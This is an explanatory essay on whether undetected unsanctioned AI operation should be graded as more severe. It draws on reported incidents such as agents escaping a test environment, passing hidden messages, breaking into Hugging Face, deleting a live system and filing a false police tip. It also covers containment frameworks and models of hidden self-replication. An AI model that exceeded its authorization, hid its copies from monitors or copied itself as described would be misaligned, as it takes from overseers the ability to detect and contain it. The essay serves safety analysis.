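# Detected and undetected unsanctioned AI operation: should they count as different levels of severity?

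## What unsanctioned operation is, and what it means for it to be detected

An AI system's operation is unsanctioned when it runs without authorization from the people responsible for it, whether or not it causes damage. The system may start without permission, keep running after permission has ended, or use computers and accounts it was not given. Researchers treat unsanctioned operation as part of the wider problem of losing control over AI, and until recently they studied it mostly through theory and laboratory tests. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that in 2026 OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all acknowledged that their models had entered real computer systems without authorization during research or security tests.

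People who handle such events grade them by severity, meaning how bad the outcome is, as distinct from how likely it was. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), for example, proposes three classes of response in proportion to severity. It is less settled whether an operation that nobody knows about is more severe than the same operation running while its developer watches.

### Three forms of unsanctioned operation

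In the first example, an AI agent does programming work on its developer's own cluster. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by running code, instead of only answering in text. The cluster also holds the agent's weights, the numbers that make up the model. The agent uses spare computing time to start another instance of itself, and the company's monitoring does not cover that instance.

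A thief, a disloyal employee or the agent itself can also move the weights out of the data centre and run the model on hardware the developer does not control. In *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy, defines a rogue deployment as a running instance of a model to which the developer's safety measures do not apply. The term covers copies inside and outside the company, whoever started them.

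Unsanctioned operation does not require an extra copy of a model, because an authorized agent can go beyond its task. In December 2025, a coding agent at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was asked to fix a routine bug and deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) cites the outage as an example of the gap between testing a model in the laboratory and monitoring it in real use. It also says that an agent legitimately deployed inside an institution can exceed its intended limits using only abilities that current systems have. Later examples were less conspicuous. Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* describes a Claude agent, built by Anthropic, that got past a paywall and collected aggregate voter counts from the state of Georgia during an internal statistics project. Another Claude model, whose task was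 to invent and perform example actions on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Safety measures may have covered all of these agents throughout, so unsanctioned operation is a broader category that includes rogue deployment.

### Why the operation itself can count as the harm

A threat model is an explicit account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and with what result. Its harm endpoint is the result that counts as the harm. In some threat models, that endpoint is the unsanctioned operation itself, before any damage occurs.

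*The Missing Boundary* (2026) states one such definition formally, for an agent moving through a series of situations. Let *s* be the state of the environment, *a* the action the agent takes, *A*(*s*) the set of actions its operator has authorized in that state, and Δ(*s*, *a*) the resulting change in what an outsider could observe. The agent is out of control if at some moment *a* ∉ *A*(*s*), Δ(*s*, *a*) ≠ ∅, and no safeguard interrupts the change. Merely planning a forbidden action does not qualify, nor does attempting one that the system blocks. The change must be observable, but the definition does not require that anyone observe it or that it cause damage.

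Redwood Research calls a rogue deployment an "instrumental" catastrophe because, once it has happened, the final catastrophe is likely and much harder to prevent. The final catastrophe is the end result, such as an AI amassing power or starting a war. A threat model that stops at the rogue deployment treats the loss of the ability to prevent harm as the outcome to be graded.

Safety engineers often distinguish hazards from losses. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists the two separately and defines a hazard as a state that can lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. One of its hazards is an AI system that works faster than its overseers can notice and intervene. On that approach, an unnoticed copy of an AI system is a hazard, and it becomes a loss only if something further goes wrong.

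The choice of endpoint affects whether detection counts toward probability or severity. If the endpoint is damage, detection comes between the operation and the endpoint. Early detection makes the damage less likely, and perhaps smaller, so much of its effect belongs under probability. If the endpoint is the operation itself, detection comes too late to make it less likely and can only affect how bad it becomes. Some disputes over severity levels are probably about where to put the endpoint.

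### Severity, probability and detectability

The detectability of an unsanctioned copy is how much oversight somebody would have needed to notice it, whether or not that oversight was in place. This is separate from how common or serious the event is. An extra copy that runs for one night and does nothing may be common and mild, and a copy that leaves the company and takes over other machines may be rare and serious, but either could be easy or hard to find.

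How easy an operation is to detect is a separate question from whether and when someone detects it. If a copy shows up plainly in a weekly chart of processor use but nobody opens the chart, it is easy to detect but undetected. A copy that normally only a full audit would reveal is hard to detect, even if a technician stumbles on it the first morning. The word "undetected" covers both operations that stay hidden because nobody looked and those that stay hidden because the system took steps to avoid notice.

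Existing severity schemes can account for more than damage. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Bollinger et al., 2025) sorts loss of control into Deviation, Bounded and Strict, and the upper two differ partly in whether anyone can still contain the system. Whether severity should also depend on whether anyone knows about the operation is a separate question.

### Four moments and two intervals

Four moments mark the course of an unsanctioned operation:

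- The start is when the system first runs, or first uses resources, without authorization.
- Detection is when someone able to act learns that the operation exists.
- Containment is when the system can no longer act or spread, even if traces of it remain.
- Disclosure is when someone tells a regulator, an affected party or the public.

The time from the start of the operation to detection is the detection delay, and the time from detection to containment is the response time. Their sum is the whole period in which the system could act, so a long delay with a fast response can leave a system as much time as a short delay with a slow response. Disclosure can come before or after containment, and when a victim goes public, it can come before the developer detects the operation.

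A claim that an operation was detected should say who detected it, because different people learn of an operation at different times and can do different things about it. A developer can stop its agents, while a company the agents have broken into can change its passwords and fix the vulnerability but may not know whose agents they were.

### The states between unknown and stopped

In the best-documented case, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that records who noticed what and when. This timeline shows how many different conditions the word "detected" has to cover.

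An unsanctioned operation can go unnoticed at first. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a software store that many runs shared, and other agents soon began doing the same. According to OpenAI, an internal team was the first to notice, around 26 May, so apparently no human knew about it for about two weeks.

Some unsanctioned operation is recorded in logs that nobody has read. After the break-in, OpenAI went back over millions of recorded model runs and found forms of cheating in training that it had missed at the time. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) put the data under review at roughly 50 petabytes. Bollinger and colleagues point out that many of the most informative records, such as a developer's internal logs of model use, are closed to outsiders. If the company does not read them,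 usually nobody else can.

An outside victim may detect a break-in before the developer knows that its agents were involved. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate internally, and on 20 July, four days after the announcement, it found evidence that its agents were involved.

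Knowledge is also uneven within the developer. The team that noticed the message-passing in late May had also seen agents reach the internet against the rules. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the significance of this was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop. They saw the activity and had the means to end it, but they seem not to have recognized it as unsanctioned. If detection requires that recognition, they fell just short of it. If seeing the activity is enough, OpenAI detected the problem before the break-in but failed in its response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is compatible with both readings, since it reports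 that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs.

A developer can also know about an operation when the authorities do not. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), the suit alleges that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times in internal tests and disclosed only 27 of those cases publicly. It also alleges that OpenAI answered an official demand for information with a 14-page letter about facts it had already disclosed. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit. If they are right, the company knew about most of the cases and nobody responsible for overseeing it did.

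The next case is an operation that is known but not fully located. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of models that drove the break-in. They later identified another version of the model, which had light traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. Tracing the effects outside the company took longer. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations by 26 September and expected to notify more.

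In the last state, the operation is known and stopped, but people can believe they have reached this state when they have not. After the agents' heavy traffic crashed the shared software store on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness they had used. This interrupted the operation but did not contain it. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had found a new way to leave each other messages and were back on the internet.

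### Three positions

People could take three positions on whether going undetected makes an operation more severe. Some would give undetected operation its own, higher level, because people who don't know about an operation can't limit what the system does next or tell how far it has already gone. Others would record detection separately, so that a report lists how severe the operation was alongside who knew of it and when. Still others would grade only the consequences. If going undetected gave the system time to do more harm, the grade already includes that harm, and raising the grade because the operation was undetected would count the harm twice.

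For example, two copies of a model might each run for ten days on the same cluster, use the same computing time and do the same slight damage. Staff notice the first copy on day one and let it run, but they don't notice the second until day ten. People who favor a higher severity level for undetected operation would rate the second copy as more severe. People who favor a separate axis for detection would give both copies the same severity but different entries for detection. Someone who counts only consequences would give both the same severity and not record detection at all.

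If the unnoticed copy instead runs for forty days and does four times the damage, all three positions can rate it as worse, so we can no longer use the case to distinguish between them. In most real incidents, an operation that goes unnoticed for longer also runs for longer and does more damage, so a bad outcome after a long delay does not by itself support a separate severity level.

The consequence view also has a difficulty, because it is unclear whether an open risk counts as a consequence. If investigators find a copy after a month and cannot tell whether it made more copies, there may be no known damage, but few people would want to rate the event's severity at zero.

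### Grading in advance and grading afterwards

That difficulty comes partly from confusing two tasks. One is grading an event that might happen, as when a planner imagines a copy running unnoticed for a month, works out what it could do in that time, and assigns a severity to the scenario. The other is grading an event that has happened, using evidence of what the system did. A provisional grade falls between the two, since someone assigns it before the extent of an incident is known and revises it later. OpenAI's case needed a provisional grade through the summer and into the autumn, while the count of affected organizations was still rising.

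An unsanctioned operation can be graded as an incident only after somebody has found it; until then, it can be graded only as a possibility. In a register of past incidents, "undetected" can therefore only mean "undetected until a certain date, by a certain party", which describes the detection delay. In a planner's scenario, the operation can remain undiscovered to the end. Anyone proposing a higher severity level for undetected operation has to specify which meaning they intend, since the arguments for one may not apply to the other.

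The register will also be missing any incidents that nobody has found yet. Bollinger and colleagues wrote on 23 June 2026 that they could not check their detection frameworks against real-world incidents because none had been confirmed. By that date, agents inside OpenAI had been passing each other messages for six weeks, and one team at the company had seen it.

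## How lost response time adds to the harm

People cannot begin to stop an operation they do not know about. The delay makes the outcome worse if they would have used the time well and the system was doing harm in the meantime. Either condition can fail, so it helps to look first at what people do once they know.

### From the first alarm to recovery

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, lists the steps of managing an incident as detection, verification, containment, neutralization and recovery. These steps closely follow the incident-response cycle that NIST, the US standards agency, recommends for computer security.

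To verify an alarm about an unfamiliar process on a cluster, staff have to find out whether anyone authorized the process, which model is running, and which accounts it can use. The more drastic the response, the surer they need to be that the alarm is real. Gruetzemacher would require extremely high confidence before anyone shuts down a power grid, and doubts that people could become that confident quickly.

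Containment takes away what a system needs to act. To contain a stray copy on its developer's cluster, an engineer may only have to end a process and revoke some credentials. A system operating globally would depend on data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power, and containing it would mean cutting off one or more of these.

Removal, which Gruetzemacher calls threat neutralization, has to happen before anyone lifts the containment, or the danger returns at nearly its old size. OpenAI had a mild version of this problem in July, when it restarted its tests and the agents were back on the internet within about a day. In Gruetzemacher's harder example, a system splits its weights across many people's phones and computers, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system once the restrictions end. Such preparations take time, so a long delay in detection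 can make removal harder even if the system did no visible damage during the delay.

Recovery repairs what the system damaged and also what the response damaged. It is slower when nobody can reconstruct what the system did.

### How delay can change the kind of response

Gruetzemacher's framework covers only extreme cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". People need a response plan for the extremely costly cases. Because no such plan would help when regaining control is impossible, Gruetzemacher proposes changing the environment beforehand, for instance by giving large power plants a manual shutdown that no software can bypass.

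The framework has three classes of response:

- Class 0 measures stay within a single data centre, and the developer may be able to carry them out alone.
- Class 1 measures restrict critical infrastructure, for example by shutting down cloud regions or cutting network connections.
- Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as electric power across wide areas, and the shutdown itself would probably affect billions of people.

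Gruetzemacher suggests moving to the next class of measures when the system is doing about as much damage as those measures would cause. Delay can therefore move an incident from one class to another. If a copy spreads undetected, measures that would have stopped it on the first day no longer reach all of it. The change may be abrupt. Gruetzemacher thinks a system too big for single-site measures is probably running in many places at once, so few incidents would require closing just two or three data centres.

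Early detection probably helps most during what Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window, the period after a capable system has become independent but before it has set up spare infrastructure or copies elsewhere. During this period, the system still depends on computers that people can identify. Gruetzemacher calls the window narrow but does not estimate its length, so a developer cannot tell from the framework whether noticing after a day would be soon enough.

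Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research institute RAND, that containment may be ineffective if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. They also consider ordinary security tools such as firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient. The warning about containment applies only to a system that uses the delay to acquire something, such as computers, money or access. A copy that sits on one machine for a month has not done so. How much delay matters therefore depends largely on how easily a system could multiply its copies.

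### Adding up the harm

A simple model makes the effect of delay easier to see. Let *h*(*t*) be the harm rate, meaning the harm the system does per day at time *t* after it starts. Let *D* be the detection delay and *R* the response time, both in days. The total harm *H* is the harm rate summed over the whole period in which the system can act:

*H* = ∫ *h*(*t*) d*t*, from *t* = 0 to *t* = *D* + *R*

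Harm depends on *D* and *R* only through their sum, so shortening either by three days prevents the same amount of harm. That amount depends on the harm rate at the end of the period, because the three days removed are the last on which the system would have acted.

Suppose the harm rate starts at one unit a day and containment takes two days once someone notices. The table gives the total harm for four patterns.

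| Harm rate | Noticed after 1 day | Noticed after 10 days | Noticed after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3 | 12 | 32 |
| Doubles every 4 days | 3.9 | 40 | 1,470 |
| Doubles every 4 days, then levels off at 4 units a day | 3.9 | 33 | 113 |
| Halves every 4 days | 2.3 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

A copy that uses a fixed amount of somebody else's computing time does harm at a roughly constant rate, so each day of delay adds the same amount. If the rate keeps doubling, waiting from day 10 to day 30 multiplies the harm by about 36. If a system takes over every machine within reach, its rate levels off once it runs out of machines, and each further day of delay adds a large but predictable amount of harm. The last row could describe an agent that copies the most valuable files first. It has done most of its damage by the tenth day, so noticing it three weeks later makes little difference.

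The four patterns are hard to tell apart for the first day or so. An investigator who catches an operation early may never learn which pattern it would have followed. In that case, an estimate of the harm avoided depends mostly on a guess about the pattern.

Some harm happens all at once rather than building up over time, as when an agent deletes a live database. Noticing the agent an hour before the deletion would prevent all of the harm, but after the deletion, noticing it helps only with repairs.

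The model also treats *D* and *R* as independent, which is often wrong. After a long delay, there may be more machines to search and fewer records to guide the search. If each extra day of delay adds half a day to the response, that day extends the harm by a day and a half. The RAND warning describes the extreme case, in which *R* never ends because the system has acquired too much for containment to work.

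### Hidden failures in industrial safety systems

Engineers who design safety equipment for chemical plants and pipelines have dealt with detection delay for decades, and they quantify it. They work with IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. A typical system has a pressure sensor, a controller and a valve that closes when the pressure rises too high. The valve seldom has to close, so it can rust open without anybody noticing.

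Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, explains how the standard and its process-industry version classify failures. A failure is dangerous if it impedes or disables the safety action. A dangerous failure counts as detected if it is evident when it occurs, or if normal operation or automatic diagnostics reveal it, and as undetected if the diagnostics miss it, even though a scheduled test will find it months later. Engineers can turn an undetected failure into a detected one by adding a diagnostic for it.

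The two kinds of failure contribute differently to the system's average unavailability, the share of the time in which it would not work if needed. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, obtain this share by multiplying the failure rate by the average time that the device is out of action. For a single device, or channel, the result is roughly:

*U* ≈ λDU · *T*/2 + λDD · *MTTR*

- *U* is the average unavailability.
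- λDU is the rate of dangerous undetected failures per hour.
- λDD is the rate of dangerous detected failures per hour.
- *T* is the time between scheduled tests, in hours.
- *MTTR*, the mean time to restoration, is the average number of hours it takes to get the device working again after a detected failure.

The formula uses *T*/2 because an undetected failure is about equally likely to occur at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The standard's full formula, which The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) sets out, also includes the repair time after the test, but a few hours add little to several months.

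Suppose a device has both failure rates at 10⁻⁶ per hour, is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours) and takes 8 hours to repair. Undetected failures contribute 10⁻⁶ × 4,380 = 0.00438, about 550 times as much as detected failures, which contribute 10⁻⁶ × 8 = 0.000008. Averaged over many years, undetected failures would leave the plant without protection for about 38 hours a year, and detected failures for about four minutes. Lundteigen calculates that even when detected failures are ten times as frequent as undetected ones, the total for a single device rises by only about 2 percent.

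The factor of 550 is the ratio of 4,380 hours to 8, so it depends on the test schedule and the repair time, not on the broken valve itself. With a weekly test it would be about 10. If the original schedule were kept but the valve were on the seabed and took half a year to replace, detected and undetected failures would contribute about equally. Lundteigen therefore warns against ignoring detected failures in equipment that is hard to reach.

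Scheduled tests also miss some faults. In the 61508 Association's example of an overpressure protection system, the average probability of failure is 0.0014 if the tests find every hidden fault, but 0.0034 if they find between 85 and 98 percent, depending on the component, because the remaining faults stay until somebody renews the equipment. Similarly, if an audit of a computer cluster can't detect certain kinds of process, unsanctioned processes of those kinds would remain after the audit.

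The standard suits this question well in one respect, because it classifies a failure as dangerous or safe by its effect, and separately as detected or undetected by how it comes to light. Detection then affects the result by changing how long the equipment is out of action. When a stuck valve goes unnoticed, engineers conclude that the plant will be unprotected for longer, which makes an accident more likely, but they do not call it a worse kind of fault.

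The analogy has other limits. A failed valve does harm only if the pressure rises while it is stuck, whereas an unsanctioned AI system may itself be causing harm. The formula therefore fits a broken monitoring tool better than the operation that the tool misses. A stuck valve also doesn't get worse with time, so the formula counts hours and doesn't account for a rising rate of harm. It assumes that failures occur at random, but an agent that starts just after an audit, by design or by accident, stays hidden for the whole interval instead of half of it on average. Finally, the formula assumes that repair makes the device as good as new. Finding a rogue copy isn't enough to restore security if the copy has already passed credentials to another machine.

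### How long network intruders go unnoticed

Human intruders in computer networks resemble unsanctioned AI systems more closely than valves do, because they act, spread and sometimes hide. Security firms measure an intruder's "dwell time", the time from break-in to discovery, which corresponds to the detection delay.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who get themselves hired by foreign companies. In 52 percent of the investigations, up from 43 percent, the victims first found evidence of the intrusion themselves. In the rest, someone outside first told them about it.

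These are Mandiant's own cases, so they over-represent organizations that hire such a firm. They also include only intrusions that somebody eventually found, which probably makes the typical delay look shorter than it is. Mandiant attributes the increase from 11 to 14 days to the number of long, hidden intrusions it handled that year, so defenders may not have become slower. Many of those intrusions were in devices at the edge of a network that record little about their own activity.

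Some of the most damaging attacks have short dwell times. Ransomware gangs reveal themselves when they lock a victim's files and demand payment. Kutscher also reports that the median time between a break-in specialist's first access and the hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The second group often has its tools in place from the start. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a case in which the second group became active about 70 minutes after the first infection, then destroyed backups and deployed ransomware. The difference between 11 and 14 days is irrelevant against an attacker this fast. Stopping such an attack while it affects a single system is much easier than recovering from what follows.

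Intruders using a tool called BRICKSTORM have stayed in networks for nearly 400 days. Many organizations delete their logs after 90 days. Kutscher writes that by the time these organizations discover such an intruder, they can no longer tell how it got in or identify everything it did.

### What delay costs

The best-known figures on delay and loss come from IBM's yearly study of data breaches. The *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted 3,558 interviews for the study about breaches at 602 organizations in 16 countries and regions, according to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control*. The breaches occurred between March 2025 and February 2026.

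According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), organizations took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. Breaches identified and contained in less than 200 days cost an average of $4.32 million, while longer ones cost $5.65 million, about 31 percent more.

The published averages do not establish SecureWorld's claim that these were the same kind of breach in the same industries and that speed explains almost the whole difference. Comparing two averages cannot separate the effect of time from other explanations. A large company with old, tangled systems may take longer to find an intruder and also lose more to one. A skilled intruder may hide better and steal more. A well-run security team may be quicker and also keep less data within intruders' reach.

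The study also counts the investigation as part of a breach's cost. Detection, escalation and lost business make up about 63 percent of the total, so a longer investigation costs more even if the intruder did nothing further. The 200-day threshold combines the time to identify a breach with the time to contain it. The expensive group therefore includes both a company that noticed on day 10 and needed 200 days to respond and one that noticed on day 205 and responded in a day. Emerging Europe adds that IBM sponsored and published the study and sells the kind of security products that its findings support.

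Even if time explained the whole 31 percent difference, the effect would be modest. It would suggest a large fixed cost and a smaller part that grows with delay, more like the lower rows of the table above than like steady doubling. This is weak evidence that delay adds to harm, and we can infer little from it about AI systems, which may copy themselves or act much faster than a human intruder.

### If the duration is known, does "undetected" add anything?

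In the model, lost response time adds nothing to the total harm. Once the harm rate on each day and the date of containment are fixed, the date on which staff noticed makes no difference. The two copies described earlier both ran for ten days and did the same slight damage, so their total harm is equal even though staff knew about one of them from the first day.

Detection could still have changed what happened during those days. People who cannot stop a system at once may be able to change passwords, warn possible victims or disconnect the most sensitive machines. Write *h*ᵤ(*t*) for the harm rate while nobody knows and *h*ₖ(*t*) for the rate once somebody does. If containment comes on the same date either way, noticing at time *D*₁ instead of the later time *D*₂ saves:

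∫ (*h*ᵤ(*t*) − *h*ₖ(*t*)) d*t*, from *t* = *D*₁ to *t* = *D*₂

Suppose a copy leaks one unit of data a day until engineers shut it down on day 10. If they discover the leak on day 2 and halve it from then on by changing passwords, the total is 6 units instead of 10. The amount leaked already reflects the benefit of early detection, so grading the incident by that amount gives the right answer without considering who knew about the leak, or when.

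A supporter of a separate severity level could reply that severity should measure loss of control rather than damage. Staff who knew about the first copy could have stopped it if it began to do something worse, but nobody was in a position to stop the second. By that measure, the second copy is worse even when the damage is identical. This is a strong argument for grading in advance, when nobody can tell whether staff will need to intervene. It is weaker afterwards, when it is clear that the second copy did nothing worse and the danger did not materialize. Aviation authorities take near misses seriously without recording them as crashes, and AI developers could treat the unwatched copy the same way.

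The argument from known duration also assumes that investigators know when the operation began and how much harm it did over time. An organization that has only 90 days of logs when it finds a 400-day-old intrusion does not know when the intrusion started and cannot reconstruct the harm rate for most of the period. The long detection delay is then evidence that there may be harm nobody has found yet, which is a good reason for a higher provisional grade. That reason weakens as investigators recover records and rule out further damage, and it disappears if they can account for the whole period. If the records cannot be recovered, the uncertainty remains and the final grade may have to allow for it.

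### When knowing changes nothing

Some operations continue after people learn of them. Thieves may be running a stolen model in a country where neither the developer nor the police can reach it. Gruetzemacher points out that Class 1 measures assume authorities can reach the system's infrastructure, and that a capable adversary may have spread to consumer devices they cannot reach. Some events may also be over before a person can decide anything. People who know about such an operation cannot act on it, so their knowledge is not detection in the sense used here, and the harm continues as if they knew nothing. They may still be able to warn others, who can protect themselves.

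In other cases, people could act but don't. They may misread what they see, as OpenAI's on-call staff apparently did in June when they advised that a hacking test did not need to stop. They may judge that a shutdown would do more harm than the system, and they may be right, since the most drastic measures in Gruetzemacher's framework are themselves catastrophic. Or they may wait for someone else to decide. Somani and colleagues find no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without such thresholds, a company could detect an operation on the first day and spend the next two weeks discussing whether it qualifies as an emergency.

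Some safety systems have to act often or continuously, so there may be no time for a repair before the next emergency. Lundteigen explains that functional safety engineers may leave a detected failure in such a system out of the reliability calculation only if the failure forces the system into a safe state, for instance by shutting the plant down. Otherwise they should treat the failure as undetected.

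Containment can also happen without detection. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental loss of control, modelled on the ones that halt stock trading in a crash or shut down a nuclear reactor when its readings leave the safe range. He argues that the response should work even when detection works badly. A stray copy of a model may also stop overnight because its credentials expire, without anyone learning that it ran. A rule that always put undetected operation on a higher severity level would rate that copy as more severe than one that staff watched for a month and left running.

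## How an unnoticed system could grow, and what limits it

Delay is most harmful when the system grows in the meantime. In hidden scaling, an unsanctioned system gains copies, computing power, money or access while nobody able to stop it knows it exists. This growth makes the system harder to contain, but it also leaves traces that make the system easier to notice.

### What a system could gain while nobody knows

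An engineer can end a single process, but once a system has spread, responders have to disable every copy, as Air, Volkov and colleagues point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a study from the research group Palisade. They also need to know that no copies are left. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had copied a model's weights further, even if only a limited group had received them.

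Extra computing power lets a system run more copies or spend longer on each problem. If that power comes from companies in several countries, responders need all of them to cooperate.

An agent with savings could rent a new machine whenever somebody shut one down. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could produce five million tokens (word fragments) a day for about $75. An agent might also take over other people's machines and pay nothing.

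Access means passwords, accounts and permissions, and a system can collect these without visibly growing. Ten copies with an administrator's password may be harder to contain than a thousand without one, because responders have to replace every credential the system could have read.

These gains can reinforce each other. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes a loop that researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere proposed in 2023. In this loop, a system earns money, buys resources, copies and improves itself, and then earns more with the additional copies.

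### How growth raises exposure

Each resource the system gains also gives somebody a chance to notice it. A rented server appears on a bill, and the owner of a hijacked server might notice the intrusion. A simple model shows how this limits growth, but it is only illustrative because nobody has measured its inputs for a real AI system.

Suppose an operation starts with *N*₀ copies and doubles every *d* days, so that after *t* days there are *N*(*t*) = *N*₀ · 2^(*t*/*d*) copies. On any day, each copy has a small chance *c* of exposing the operation to someone able to act, independently of the others. The chance of exposure on a given day is then roughly *c* · *N*(*t*). Adding this up from the start to day *T* gives the accumulated exposure:

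∫ *c* · *N*(*t*) d*t* = (*c* · *d* / ln 2) · (*N*(*T*) − *N*₀), from *t* = 0 to *t* = *T*

The probability that nobody has noticed by day *T* is *e* raised to minus this amount. It falls to one half when the accumulated exposure reaches ln 2, or about 0.69. Solving for the number of copies gives the median size at detection:

*N*(median) = *N*₀ + (ln 2)² / (*c* · *d*)

All the cases in the table start with ten copies.

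| Doubling time | Daily chance of exposure per copy | Median size at detection | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.0001 | about 490 copies | 56 days |
| 10 days | 0.00001 | about 4,800 copies | 89 days |
| 5 days | 0.0001 | about 970 copies | 33 days |
| 20 days | 0.0001 | about 250 copies | 93 days |
| No growth | 0.0001 | 10 copies | 693 days |

When each copy is ten times harder to notice, the operation is about ten times larger at detection but lasts only 33 days longer, because growing tenfold takes only three or four more doublings. If the system grows faster, it is detected earlier but is larger by then. Outcomes also vary widely around the median. In the first case, the system has a one in ten chance of passing 1,600 copies before anyone notices.

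The last row shows how much growth shortens the time a system is likely to go undetected. Ten copies that never multiply have an even chance of staying undetected for almost two years. If they double every ten days, that time falls to eight weeks. Both cases amount to about 6,900 copy-days (the number of copies multiplied by the days they run), so if each copy did a fixed amount of harm per day, the median harm before detection would be the same. The growing system would do that harm sooner, and responders would start with 490 copies that were still doubling, instead of ten.

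Epidemiologists use the same model for diseases that spread before anyone diagnoses a case. In *A useful relationship between epidemiology and queueing theory* (2008), detections arrive at a rate proportional to the number of infected people. *Probabilistic Models for the (sub)Tree(s) of Life* (2016) notes that the number of cases at first detection is not enough to work out how the outbreak developed. The formula above has the same weakness, since it depends on *c* and *d* only through their product. A find of 490 copies would be equally typical of a system that was easy to notice and doubled daily for less than a week, and of one that was very hard to notice and doubled every 100 days for a year and a half. An investigator would need logs or other evidence to tell them apart.

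The model assumes that the first exposure is enough and that news of it arrives at once. *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics* gives a formula for outbreaks where authorities need several positive tests and results are delayed. The average number of cases at detection rises in proportion to the number of positive tests required, and is multiplied again for each generation of infection that passes before a result arrives. If a company's staff dismissed two alarms and acted on the third, the operation would on average have added three times as many copies as if they had acted on the first. If every alarm took 20 days to reach someone able to act, a system that doubled every ten days would be four times as large by then.

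A developer can also raise the chance of exposure by regularly inspecting some of its machines. *Efficient use of sentinel sites*, a study of honeybee pests in the UK, models detection through both regular inspections at a small share of sites and the daily chance that somebody happens to notice an infection. Suppose a developer thoroughly inspected 1 percent of its machines every month, and copies landed on machines at random. In the first case in the table, the median size at detection would fall from 490 to about a quarter of that. An agent that could tell which machines the developer inspected would avoid them, and the benefit would disappear.

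### When the copies are not independent

The assumption that copies expose themselves independently matters a great deal. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) examines the chance that at least one of several agents escapes its limits. Bouke points out that agents that never communicate can still be correlated, because they may share a model, a task or an environment. Without independence, the chance that at least one escapes can be as low as the chance for one agent and is at most the sum of the individual chances.

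These limits hold for exposures as well as escapes. If 490 copies each have a 0.01 percent chance of exposure on a given day, the chance that at least one is exposed lies between 0.01 and 4.9 percent. The model treats exposures as independent, which gives 4.8 percent, nearly the best case for people trying to detect the operation. But copies of one AI model that run the same software from the same account may all pass a monitor for the same reason. In the extreme case, growing to 490 copies would make the operation no easier to notice than a single copy.

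The chance of detecting each copy may also change as the operation grows. *Estimating undetected Ebola spillovers* compared two statistical models of how health authorities notice clusters of Ebola. The first assumed that every case had the same chance of detection. Its best estimate of that chance was 8.4 percent, so authorities would notice about 58 percent of ten-case clusters. The second, in which the chance depends on the size of the cluster, fitted the data better. In that model, authorities notice a single case only 2.4 percent of the time but almost always notice a cluster of more than ten.

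AI systems could resemble the Ebola clusters in this respect. One extra process is easy to overlook on a large cluster, but several hundred may use up the spare capacity and cause legitimate work to fail. The crash of OpenAI's shared software store in July was a disruption of this kind. If exposure works this way, small operations are less likely to be discovered than the model implies, and large ones are more likely. Correlation between copies makes large operations harder to discover, and there is no data on which effect is stronger.

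### What replication tests have found

The growth model also assumes that a system can copy itself and find somewhere to run. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) measures the skills this would take with a set of tests called RepliBench. They cover obtaining a model's weights and computing power, copying a model onto that computing power, and keeping the copy running. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

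The UK AI Security Institute nevertheless thought that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because it had simplified the tasks and a real system would have to complete them in sequence while staying undetected. Models were best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto machines and keep their access. The institute concludes that a model probably can't replicate if it can't do all the component tasks in RepliBench, but that it may still fail at the whole even if it can. It had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

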